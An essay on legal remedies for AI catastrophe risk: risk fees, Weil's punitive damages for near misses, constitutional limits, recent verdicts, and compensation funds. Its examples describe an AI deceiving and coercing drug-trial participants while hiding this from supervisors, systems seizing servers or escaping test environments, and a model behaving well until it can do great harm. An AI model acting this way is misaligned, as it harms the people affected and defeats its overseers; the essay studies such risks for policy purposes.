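The weakness is that the fee depends on experts' estimates of the risk. Trout's survey could get experts to report their beliefs honestly, but they might all be wrong, and for human extinction no later experience could correct them. Suppose officials counted only American deaths, at $13 million each. If the experts put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 a year, the fee would be about $4.4 trillion, which amounts to a ban. At 1 in 1 million, it would be about $4.4 billion, which the largest developers might simply pay.

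## Punitive damages for risks that cannot be compensated

Trout's fee would make a developer pay for the risk of catastrophe before each training run. Weil would have courts charge for the same risk later, through punitive damages, when a smaller accident shows how much worse things could have gone. The plaintiff in such a case has been hurt, so she has standing, and the developer can afford to compensate her. The obstacle is the size of the award, which might be 100 times her loss.

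### The multiplier

American courts award punitive damages to punish malice or recklessness. Economists tend to ask instead how often wrongdoers avoid paying. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. They set total damages by Shavell's usual rule, *H/p*, where *H* is the size of each harm and *p* is the fraction of harms that the defendant pays for.

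For example, if a company causes four injuries of $100,000 each and only one victim successfully sues, *H* is $100,000 and *p* is 0.25. The court should award that victim $400,000, which equals the total harm the company caused. Of that, $100,000 compensates her and $300,000 is punitive.

Under this rule, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is *(1 − p)/p*. The ratio is 3 to 1 for a company that pays for a quarter of its harms, 9 to 1 for one that pays for a tenth, and 99 to 1 for one that pays for a hundredth. A company that always gets caught would owe no punitive damages, however badly it had behaved, while a merely careless company could owe a great deal if most of its victims never found out who had hurt them.

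Calandrillo (2012) would award punitive damages only where wrongdoers might escape liability, and even when their behaviour was not egregious. Judges have not taken this advice. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Weil guessed that this is because many people think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, so it seems wrong to them to punish a company that was careless at most.

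### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

The multiplier does not work when nobody could collect for a catastrophe, because *p* is then zero. Weil would therefore impose punitive damages for near misses, which are compensable accidents that could have been far worse or that reveal the risk of a far larger one.

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. He would give each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

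Although the participants were unlucky, everyone else was lucky that the system's willingness to deceive people came to light in a drug trial, before it could do more damage. Weil compares punitive damages for this kind of risk to the law on attempted murder, which courts punish more severely than an assault that causes the same injury.

Not every accident reveals a larger danger. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for a plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, that takes account of this:

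*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- *CT* is all the compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a measure that halves her expected harm also halves that risk, *EP* is 1. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.
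- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

In a hypothetical case, a model with $100 million of uninsurable expected harm injures two people, who each lose $1 million. It deliberately deceives the first and misreads the second's handwriting. If *EP* is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the misreading, the average is 0.6. The first plaintiff would get about $83 million in punitive damages and the second about $17 million.

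The award also has to make up for the years in which nothing goes wrong. If a developer's models have a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If a near miss leads to a lawsuit only once in 50 years, the punitive award in that lawsuit has to be $5 billion. That is 100 times the compensatory damages if those are $50 million. A 9-to-1 limit would reduce the award to $450 million, or 9% of the amount needed.

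A limit also changes which precautions are worth buying. The table shows how much each of three precautions would reduce this developer's expected annual damages.

| What the precaution halves | Compensation only | Punitive damages capped at 9 to 1 | Weil's full award |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of near misses and of catastrophe | $0.5 million | $5 million | $50.5 million |
| The chance of near misses only | $0.5 million | $5 million | $0.5 million |
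| The chance of catastrophe only | Nothing | Nothing | $50 million |

With the full award, a developer gains almost nothing by preventing only the visible accidents, because the punitive award in each remaining lawsuit doubles. With the cap, it saves $5 million whether it makes the model safer or only prevents the accidents that get it sued, and it saves nothing by reducing the chance of catastrophe alone. A capped version of the proposal would therefore raise some money for victims but lose most of its purpose.

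Weil's account of *CT* seems to contain a mistake that would have a similar effect. The formula arrives at $5 billion by using expected compensable harm, which is $1 million a year in this example. But he also suggests that a court could add up the harm a system has actually done, since its developer would presumably withdraw it after the first failure. For a model in its first year of use, the plaintiffs would then share $100 million. Most models are not used for fifty years, so most developers would pay nothing, and one whose model did fail would pay far too little. The drug trial has the same problem. Its $2 billion award is the right size only if the system was almost certain to cause a near miss. If the chance was 1 in 10, the developer could expect to pay $200 million for $2 billion of risk.

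The hardest number to find is *N*. Weil would start with particular ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, testers would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. Multiplying the two and adding up the expected harms gives a minimum, because testers may have missed some dangers. The estimate has to reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the model. The accident can help testers decide where to look, but it shouldn't raise the estimate, since the developer could not have known about it.

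Somebody must also set the threshold above which a disaster is too large to compensate. Weil used $1 trillion in his paper, though he told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for a developer that proved it had more cover. Only compensatory damages would cover harm below the threshold, so that the developer didn't pay for the same risk twice.

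In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can recover the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive. He doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his argument would reach such an absurd result, but he would prefer a statute that settled the question.

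### What the Constitution allows

The U.S. Supreme Court first struck down a large punitive award as excessive in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). An Alabama doctor had bought a new BMW for about $40,000, not knowing that the company had repainted it. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages. It apparently used a crude multiplier, counting $4,000 for each of the roughly 1,000 repainted cars that BMW had sold across the country. Alabama's highest court halved the award, and the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the remaining $2 million as grossly excessive.

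The justices reasoned that a company is entitled to fair notice of how severe a penalty might be. They told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the plaintiff's harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. They added that a state may punish a company to protect the state's own consumers, but not consumers nationwide. Only 14 of the repainted cars had been sold in Alabama. The state court then decided on $50,000 in punitive damages, close to the $56,000 total for 14 losses of $4,000 each.

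The Campbells, a Utah couple, won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from their insurer, State Farm, which had refused to settle a claim against them. The state court justified the punitive damages partly by reasoning that State Farm would be punished in at most 1 of every 50,000 such cases. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court answered that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. It wrote that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and suggested that even 4 to 1 might be close to the limit. The Utah court then cut the punitive damages to about $9 million.

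A single-digit limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages works for a company that pays for at least a tenth of the harm it causes. If the company pays for less, the multiplier gives a higher ratio than most courts will accept. Calandrillo thinks the limit "makes zero sense" economically and wants the Court to abolish it.

The limit is not absolute. The Court said that there were no rigid benchmarks, and that a higher ratio might be acceptable when especially bad conduct did little financial damage or the injury was hard to detect. The Court also considers potential harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages against $19,000 in compensation because the defendant's fraudulent scheme could have cost the victim millions had it worked. This reasoning could help in near-miss cases, but in *State Farm* the Court referred to potential harm "to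 the plaintiff". If an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the potential harm to the hundred drug-trial participants is a tiny part of the total.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious problem. Mayola Williams's husband, a heavy smoker, died of lung cancer. Her lawyer told an Oregon jury to think of all the other smokers in the state, and the jury awarded her $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who are not in the case. The jury may consider the danger to others only in deciding how reprehensible the conduct was.

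The award Weil proposes would be almost entirely for danger to people who are not in the case. A lawyer defending it could argue that the majority worried about companies having no chance to answer strangers' claims, for example by showing that a particular smoker knew the risks. Nobody will ever bring a separate claim over human extinction, so the company would lose no individual defences. The argument is respectable, but a court would have to extend the law to accept it. Trout calls the proposal an unprecedented use of punitive damages that may violate due process.

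The limit on state interests could shrink the award further. California has about 0.5% of the world's population. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally, and a California court could count only Californians, the $5 billion in the example would fall to about $24 million, less than half of the compensatory damages.

Oregon's Supreme Court upheld the 97-to-1 award in *Williams* again in 2008, on a procedural ground, and the US Supreme Court let that decision stand. Oregon's courts had already upheld the award despite *State Farm*. *Punishing Tobacco Industry Misconduct* argues that several appeals courts had wrongly treated the single-digit remark as a strict rule, and cites the Oregon case, in which judges had found fraud, as a possible change in that trend. An AI developer that deployed a model in good faith would be a much weaker candidate for such an award.

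### What a legislature could change

Most states require malice, recklessness or something similar before a jury can award punitive damages. Weil's proposal needs to apply to ordinary carelessness and to strict liability, because a developer can create a large risk without being reckless. State courts could drop the requirement, but he thinks they are unlikely to. Judges could treat AI training as an abnormally dangerous activity without affecting other industries, but they could not easily change the basis of punitive damages for AI companies alone, as a legislature could by writing a law that applies only to AI.

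A statute that set out the formula in advance would also help with due process, because developers would have notice of the penalty. Weil thinks this might be enough to satisfy the Supreme Court. The legislature could also set a civil penalty of similar size for creating the same risk, since courts compare punitive damages with such penalties. Congress could do more than a state, because it has an interest in protecting the whole country.

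Judges have long given legislatures more freedom than juries to set penalties. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty, under an Arkansas statute, against a railway that had overcharged a passenger 66 cents, a ratio of about 114 to 1. But $75 would not have ruined the railway, and a judge might react very differently to $5 billion. A statute also can't override *Williams*. A legislature might avoid that case by making the charge a fine payable to the state, which would not depend on what happened to one plaintiff, but the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply.

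Legislators could also write a simpler formula. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a checklist of warning signs, such as whether a system had improved itself, with damages multiplied by a fixed factor for each sign present. He wanted to leave juries less discretion. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree, and that nothing justifies giving them all equal weight. A checklist would be easier to apply than Weil's formula, but a developer could avoid the listed signs without making its model much safer.

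A plaintiff doesn't need $20 million to make up for a $100,000 injury. The only reason to pay her so much is to give her and her lawyer a motive to sue, and a much smaller share would do that. Weil suggests that legislation could send part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. Some states already take a share of punitive damages, including Georgia, which takes 75% in product liability cases.

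None of this looks likely soon. Weil admitted to Filan that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make suing harder. Many states cap punitive damages, and Nebraska doesn't allow them. Weil hopes that a future alarm about AI will make politicians consider a ban or a pause, and that charging companies for risk will then look moderate.

### What juries have awarded and courts have kept

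The best-known punitive award for an industrial disaster followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In March 1989 the tanker struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon knew the captain had a drinking problem and had left him in command. In 1994 a jury awarded fishermen, landowners and Alaska Natives $5 billion in punitive damages, about equal to Exxon's profit that year. An appeals court reduced this to $2.5 billion. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) the Supreme Court cut it to about $507.5 million, which matched the compensatory damages and equaled about four days of Exxon's profit at the time.

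That ruling interpreted maritime law, not the Constitution, so its 1-to-1 limit doesn't bind courts outside maritime cases. The unpredictability of punitive awards troubled the justices, who cited studies that put the median ratio below 1 to 1. Under the multiplier rule, even $507.5 million was too much, because a tanker leaking oil on a reef was sure to be noticed and Exxon had almost no chance of escaping liability. Anyone who thinks punitive damages should punish reckless conduct will find that conclusion hard to accept.

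*Benavides v. Tesla* is closer to AI. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jurors ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

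Tesla appealed on both Florida law and due process grounds, according to Expert Institute, and it cites a Florida appeals court that refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. WLF (2026), a legal group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues in a supporting brief that the driver was mostly to blame and that Tesla followed industry standards. If following industry standards ruled out punitive damages, companies that all took the same excessive risk would never owe them.

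In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia sided with Tesla, asking the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, because "net" compensation counts only Tesla's own share. If the limit were instead three times the full $129 million that the jury thought the victims had lost, it would be $387 million, and the punitive award could stand. The court appears not to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

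Treated as a multiplier, the award would be about right if Tesla could expect to pay for 18% of the harm it caused in such crashes. Nobody gave the jury that figure, but it isn't absurd. Earlier Autopilot suits had ended without a trial. According to Electrek, Bloom also sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an outside researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A company that can withhold evidence is less likely to pay for the harm it causes, and the multiplier is meant to correct for that.

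The third case concerns a product that injures people slowly. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing platforms that harmed a 20-year-old woman who had used them since childhood. KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and found that the companies acted with malice. The jury then added $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026).

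Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Levine (2026) says in *Social Media Addiction Trial Update* that both companies still plan to appeal.

Meta's punitive damages equal about 18 minutes of its 2025 profit. The verdict worries the company because, according to Insurance Journal, more than 3,000 people and families have similar claims against social media companies. At $6 million each, those claims would total over $18 billion. When so many victims sue, there is less need for a multiplier.

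| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages at their highest | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMW v. Gore* | $4,000 | $4 million | 1,000 to 1 | Cut to $50,000 |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Cut to about $9 million |
| *Philip Morris v. Williams* | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Stood |
| *Exxon Valdez* | $507.5 million | $5 billion | 10 to 1 | Cut to $507.5 million |
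| *Benavides v. Tesla* | $42.6 million | $200 million | 4.7 to 1 | Upheld at trial, on appeal |
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | $3 million | $3 million | 1 to 1 | Upheld at trial |

The highest ratio to survive came with an award of $79.5 million. The $5 billion award in the near-miss example would need about the same ratio but would be 63 times as large. In all six cases the plaintiffs sued over something that had already happened, and none of the awards charged a company for a catastrophe that had not happened.

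### Whether near misses would come first

The proposal does nothing about a catastrophe that gives no warning. The most worrying AI system might be one that behaves perfectly until it is able to do enormous damage. It would never injure anybody in a way that led to a suit, so its developer would never pay punitive damages.

Weil concedes the point but replies that the proposal can work with few near misses, as long as each dangerous system has a good chance of causing one before it causes something worse. In principle it could work with none, because developers that expect to pay for near misses may work hard enough to avoid them all. He also thinks a dangerous system could easily reveal itself early. It might pursue only a narrow goal, such as finishing a drug trial, and have no reason to avoid being caught afterwards. Or it might try to seize control of its servers and fail.

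Recent events support him to some extent. OpenAI has admitted to California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, so failures do not seem to be rare, though few have produced a plaintiff with large damages. Frequent near misses would also make the constitutional problem much easier. If the developer in the example faced one such suit every year instead of every 50 years, each award would have to be only $100 million, twice the compensation. If it faced one every 5,000 years, the award would have to be $500 billion, and few developers could pay it.

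This suggests the proposal would work best against dangers that often show up in small ways, such as agents that break out of test environments. Weil accepts that other policies are needed for dangers that don't.

### Whether juries could price a tiny risk

The award in the example depends on a probability of 1 in 100,000. If an expert persuaded the jury that the probability was 1 in 10,000, the award would be $50 billion, and at 1 in a million it would be $500 million. Experts on AI risk disagree by more than this factor of 100.

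Weil answers that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on a guess about the size of that risk, even if the guess is unstated. A regulator has to guess before anything has gone wrong, while a jury knows how a particular system failed. Juries already put figures on pain and suffering without a formula. Weil adds that their estimates of the risk needn't be accurate, because developers will still expect to pay roughly the right amount if the errors are as likely to be too high as too low.

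Judges would upset that balance, because they reduce awards that are too high but rarely increase those that are too low. Suppose juries were equally likely to award $500 million or $9.5 billion, which averages $5 billion. If judges reduced every award above $5 billion to that amount, the average would fall to $2.75 billion. Bankruptcy also lowers the average, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

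There is also some evidence that people don't think about punishment the way the multiplier requires. In experiments that Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman published in 2000, people did not award higher punitive damages when told that the wrongdoer had been less likely to be caught. Exxon had funded some of the mock-jury research from this period, so the Supreme Court declined to rely on it in the *Valdez* case. Jurors might do better with a clear instruction and a worked example, but Weil's formula is much harder to apply than dividing by *p*.

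Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised and erratic, and to leave out much of what experts know. He also doubts developers would respond by making their models safer, because good lawyers might be a better investment. In the $5 billion case, a legal team that raised the company's chance of winning by ten percentage points would be worth up to $500 million. Trout's proposed fee avoids this legal fight over a single accident, although a developer could still spend money disputing the experts' survey.

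Other developers might not respond to punitive damages because they think the risk is imaginary. Weil would therefore also require insurance, so that a developer has to convince an insurer before proceeding.

### Whether companies would hide the accidents

In Filan's interview, Weil also says he worries that developers would remove the embarrassing failures and leave the dangerous ones. For instance, a company could train a model never to lie to customers but do nothing about what the model would do if it gained control of a power grid.

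His formula is supposed to prevent this. As the earlier table shows, a developer that halves its near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe saves only the compensation, because the punitive damages in each remaining case double. But the jury would have to notice that near misses had become less likely but a catastrophe had not, and the company would have most of the evidence. If the company eliminated near misses, there would be no case in which to award punitive damages. The limit on ratios would make the problem worse, because once an award reaches the cap, it can't rise as near misses become rarer.

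A developer might also pay its first victims well to settle secretly. Such a settlement would still deter, because a plaintiff with a strong claim to $5 billion would demand a large sum, but the secrecy could keep other victims, regulators and rival developers from learning what had gone wrong. A statute could forbid secret settlements of near-miss claims, or require the developer to report the accident to a regulator before settling.

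Companies could avoid the awards more simply by moving. Weil warns that if one country imposed heavy damages for uninsurable risk, development might shift to countries that didn't. A judgment is also hard to enforce against a developer with few assets in the country where the injury happened. Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Punitive damages would be especially hard to include. The highest courts of Germany and Japan have refused to enforce the punitive part of American judgments, reasoning that punishment is a matter for criminal law.

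## One incident taken through every remedy

In this invented incident, a developer sells an AI agent that finds flaws in software. Its tests showed that the agent would help criminals who pretended to be security staff, but the developer released it anyway. Criminals use the agent to break into a system that handles card payments across the United States, and for nine days most cards don't work.

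- Ten million households lose $200 each in late fees and missed shifts, or $2 billion altogether.
- Two thousand firms lose $8 billion, an average of $4 million each.
- The public bears another $30 billion of disruption, such as hours spent queuing for cash, cancelled medical appointments and police overtime. Nobody has a legal claim for any of it.

The harm comes to $40 billion. The developer has $12 billion in assets and a $500 million insurance policy, which is about the most catastrophe coverage Trout expects any insurer to sell.

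### The four questions

A loss of $200 is too small for an individual suit, but a class action should work. One outage caused all the losses, and the households never accepted the developer's terms, so they haven't waived any rights. Each firm has enough at stake to sue alone. The $30 billion is spread too thinly even for a class action, because hardly anyone could prove her share.

Nobody had to register anything before the attack, but if the developer goes bankrupt, the court will set a deadline for claims. Under the U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate*, a creditor who files late is usually paid only after everyone who filed on time, unless she hadn't heard about the case. A family owed $200 could easily miss the deadline.

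The attack has already happened, so only a state that wants to prevent another one has to argue about what might happen. The developer could pay the $10 billion that victims can claim, but not the full $40 billion.

None of this establishes liability. The developer would blame the criminals, and courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial losses. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the model bill on strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove fault, because the attack significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The disruption would also remove the usual limit on state penalties of $5 million per violation. But the bill doesn't specify which kinds of loss victims can recover, so the developer could still contest claims for purely financial losses.

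### Where the money goes

Assume that the courts hold the developer liable for the full $10 billion, and ignore legal fees and delays. The firms collect $8 billion, including the insurer's $500 million.

The households' class action wins $2 billion. The payment company's records show who lost money, so the court sends out cheques without asking anyone to apply. If 67% of households cash them, as people do with the FTC's refunds, 6.7 million households receive $1.34 billion. (If households had to apply and a tenth did so, they would receive $200 million.) A second round of cheques would overpay households that have already recovered their losses, so the judge gives the remaining $660 million to groups that protect consumers from payment fraud and outages. That cy pres award may do some good, but it doesn't repay the 3.3 million households that didn't cash their cheques.

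Next, the states win penalties of $2,000 for each affected household, or $20 billion in total. Juries also award punitive damages. Compensation covers only a quarter of the harm, so Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier gives a 3 to 1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, or $30 billion in punitive damages. The ratio is well within the single-digit limit, although under *Williams* a jury could not reach it by punishing the developer for harming people outside the case.

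Only $2.5 billion is left to pay these awards of $50 billion. If everyone receives the same proportion of their award, they get five cents on the dollar.

| Step | Paid | To whom | Money left | Harm not yet made good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | Nobody | $12.5 billion | $40 billion |
| Firms' suits | $8 billion | 2,000 firms | $4.5 billion | $32 billion |
| Class action | $1.34 billion | 6.7 million households | $3.16 billion | $30.66 billion |
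| Cy pres | $0.66 billion | Consumer groups | $2.5 billion | $30.66 billion |
| State penalties | $1 billion | State governments | $1.5 billion | $29.66 billion, if the states spend it all on repairing the disruption |
| Punitive damages | $1.5 billion | Firms and households | Nothing | $29.66 billion |

The last $1.5 billion goes to people who have already recovered their losses or had the chance to. Larger punitive damages, which Weil would want if the attack revealed a risk of something far worse, would only take money from the states. As for deterrence, penalties and punitive damages together raise the developer's own bill from $9.5 billion to $12 billion, and they would raise it much more for a company with $100 billion.

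### Who gets paid first

Bankruptcy law, like the table, puts compensation first. In a liquidation, the U.S. Code ranks fines, penalties and punitive damages below ordinary claims, except to the extent that they compensate for an actual financial loss. A lien on the developer's property doesn't improve a state's position. Creditors of the same rank share in proportion to what the developer owes them. If the developer reorganises instead, a creditor who rejects the plan must still receive at least what a liquidation would have paid.

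This ranking seems right, because paying a penalty before compensating the victims would mostly hurt the victims. It also gives a state a reason to seek restitution for residents instead of a penalty when a company's finances are shaky.

Before bankruptcy there is no such order, so whoever wins a judgment first can collect first. The next table shows what the remaining victims would get in four versions of the incident.

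| What happens | Money left | Compensation still owed | Paid on each dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer files for bankruptcy before paying anyone | $12.5 billion | $10 billion | $1 |
| The states first collect a $4 billion settlement | $8.5 billion | $10 billion | 85 cents |
| 100 firms first collect their losses plus punitive damages at 9 to 1 | $8.5 billion | $9.6 billion | 89 cents |
| The developer files first, but its assets sell for half their value | $6.5 billion | $10 billion | 65 cents |

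In the third row, each of the first 100 firms gets $40 million for a $4 million loss. A bankruptcy trustee can often recover payments that the developer made in the 90 days before it filed, so a firm that collected shortly before the filing might have to give the money back. Florida generally allows punitive damages only once for the same course of conduct. That leaves more money for later victims, but the whole punitive award goes to whoever reaches trial first.

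A judge can sometimes prevent the race by putting every claim on a limited fund into one compulsory class action. But in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), an asbestos case, the Supreme Court threw out a settlement of this kind, partly because the two sides had agreed on the size of the fund instead of proving it.

The second row could happen because a state settlement usually doesn't end private suits. Meta's settlement covered 48 states (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026) but left thousands of private and school-district suits open (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026). Meta earns enough to pay both the states and the other plaintiffs, but the invented developer doesn't, so if the states won $4 billion, it would cost households and firms $1.5 billion.

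Legislators have dealt with this conflict elsewhere. When companies fix prices, a state attorney general can sue under federal law for residents' losses, and residents who don't opt out are bound by the result. Since 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission has been able to put penalties into a fund for defrauded investors. An AI statute could put the states' penalties into a similar fund for victims, at least until they had recovered their losses. The states could also collect their $4 billion in ten yearly instalments. If the developer failed after the first, only $400 million would have gone to the states, and any unpaid penalties would rank behind compensation.

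### What bankruptcy and insurance leave out

As with Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, the states could win a money judgment during the bankruptcy but not collect it from the company. An appeals court opinion published by FindLaw confirms this limit. But if a court had issued an injunction ordering the developer to fix the agent's safeguards, the states could keep enforcing it while their $20 billion penalty ranked behind the other debts. They would also need to make sure the injunction bound anyone who bought the agent from the bankrupt company.

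The insurer's $500 million went towards compensation, and in many states it could not have gone towards punitive damages. California and New York don't let a company insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct, on the theory that the punishment should hurt the wrongdoer. California also bans insurance for penalties and restitution when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law, the law under which he has sued OpenAI. Some companies get around bans on punitive cover by buying it in Bermuda.

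Bans on insuring punitive damages make sense for fraud. They fit badly with Weil's plan, which relies both on punitive damages for unlikely catastrophes and on insurers that charge developers for the risk. If an insurer can't cover punitive damages, its premium won't reflect them, and a developer that expects to be bankrupt before it has to pay them has little reason to care about them. To keep both parts of the plan, a legislature would have to allow insurance for punitive damages that don't depend on malice.

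### The oil spill fund

Congress has sometimes set up a fund so that victims don't have to sue. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay for a clean-up immediately, before anyone has established who is to blame. Someone who loses money because of a spill normally asks the polluter first. If the polluter refuses, or hasn't settled after 90 days, she can ask the fund, which then tries to recover the money from the polluter. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report on harms from AI agents, Haykel (2025) points out that recovering the money this way preserves the deterrent.

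In the invented case, a similar fund could pay the households within months and then take their place among the developer's creditors. The developer would owe the same amount, but the households would not have to wait for a bankruptcy court, and the fund would be less likely than they would to miss the deadline.

The oil fund's money comes mainly from a tax on oil, most recently nine cents a barrel. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) reports that the balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, or about $500 million a year. At that pace, an AI fund would take about 60 years to reach $30 billion. Political support for the tax also varies. The tax lapsed from 1994 to 2006 and expired again on December 31, 2025, according to the IRS (2026).

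Even a full fund may not cover the cost of a disaster. The 1990 law that authorized the fund's use capped spending at $1 billion per spill. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, BP set aside $20 billion for claims, which worked because the company could afford it.

The same 1990 law has a more useful lesson for the $30 billion, because Congress used it to create plaintiffs for losses that had none. Under it, governments can claim for lost tax revenue and extra public services, and officials acting as trustees can claim for damage to natural resources on the public's behalf. A similar AI statute could let cities claim for police overtime after an attack, though it would still be hard to put a dollar value on hours spent in a queue.

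New claimants would compete with the old ones for the same money. If governments could claim for $3 billion of the disruption, total claims would rise to $13 billion, slightly more than the developer and its insurer have. Households and firms would then get 96 cents on the dollar.

### The vaccine injury programme

Congress created a fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong, but they generally can't sue the manufacturer until they have gone through the program. A tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents pays for the fund, and awards for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000, according to HRSA (2025), the agency that runs it.

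Since 1988 the programme has paid out about $5.6 billion. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) lists 13,310 successful petitions and 13,360 dismissed ones. In that time, lawyers have received about 13 cents for every dollar paid to petitioners, even though the programme usually pays the lawyers of people who lose. That is far cheaper than the dollar or more in Shavell's estimates for ordinary lawsuits, though the 13-cent figure leaves out the government's own costs. The advantage is shrinking, and in the 2025 budget year lawyers received about 45 cents per dollar.

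The programme is also slower than Congress intended. Under the rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), officials called special masters are supposed to decide petitions within 240 days. A government study in 2014 found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken an average of five and a half years, or about three and a half without the many claims about autism. The average is now two to three years. The law allows only eight special masters, and the programme decided 1,307 petitions in the 2025 budget year. At that rate, it would need about 18 months to decide petitions from the 2,000 firms and more than 7,600 years to decide those from the ten million households.

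An AI fund would therefore have to pay households automatically, and it could adapt a rule from the vaccine programme. The programme lists certain injuries for each vaccine, and if one appears within a set time after the injection, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. After a payment outage, officials could publish the dates and the affected accounts, and send each account holder $200.

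Setting the levy would be harder. From 2006 to 2024, manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses, and 11,050 petitions from those years succeeded. Officials can use figures like these to estimate next year's claims, but nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

Delay can also send people back to court, because petitioners may leave the programme if it misses the 240-day deadline. One lawyer had started and withdrawn about 320 cases so that his clients could sue Merck over its Gardasil vaccine. Copying the manufacturers' legal protection would also be dangerous. Regulators examine a vaccine before anyone can sell it, so lawsuits are not the main safeguard. If AI developers got the same protection without a similar check, a flat levy would give the invented developer no reason to take its failed tests seriously.

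### Proposals for AI funds

*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* suggested a compensation fund in 2021 for AI harms so unforeseeable that the law can't assign responsibility for them. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a narrower, state-backed compensation scheme for people hurt while companies test AI under temporary legal exemptions.

Haykel has the most practical suggestions. A no-fault fund for AI agents would need a schedule of payments for each kind of loss. It would also need reports of past incidents, as did the insurers that Schwarcz and Wolff studied. He suggests starting with a pilot, such as one covering financial agents' unauthorised purchases above a minimum amount. He also warns against making membership voluntary, since the safest developers might stay out to avoid paying for the others. A pilot could probably handle the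 households' $200 losses, but officials would learn much less from it about a $40 billion attack.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a version of Weil's idea that frontier developers should share the losses from a catastrophe. The other developers would normally pay only what the responsible company couldn't. Friedman models this on the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, based on a formula that might include its computing power and AI revenue. Friedman wants the developers to monitor one another, and would exempt their safety agreements from competition law if necessary.

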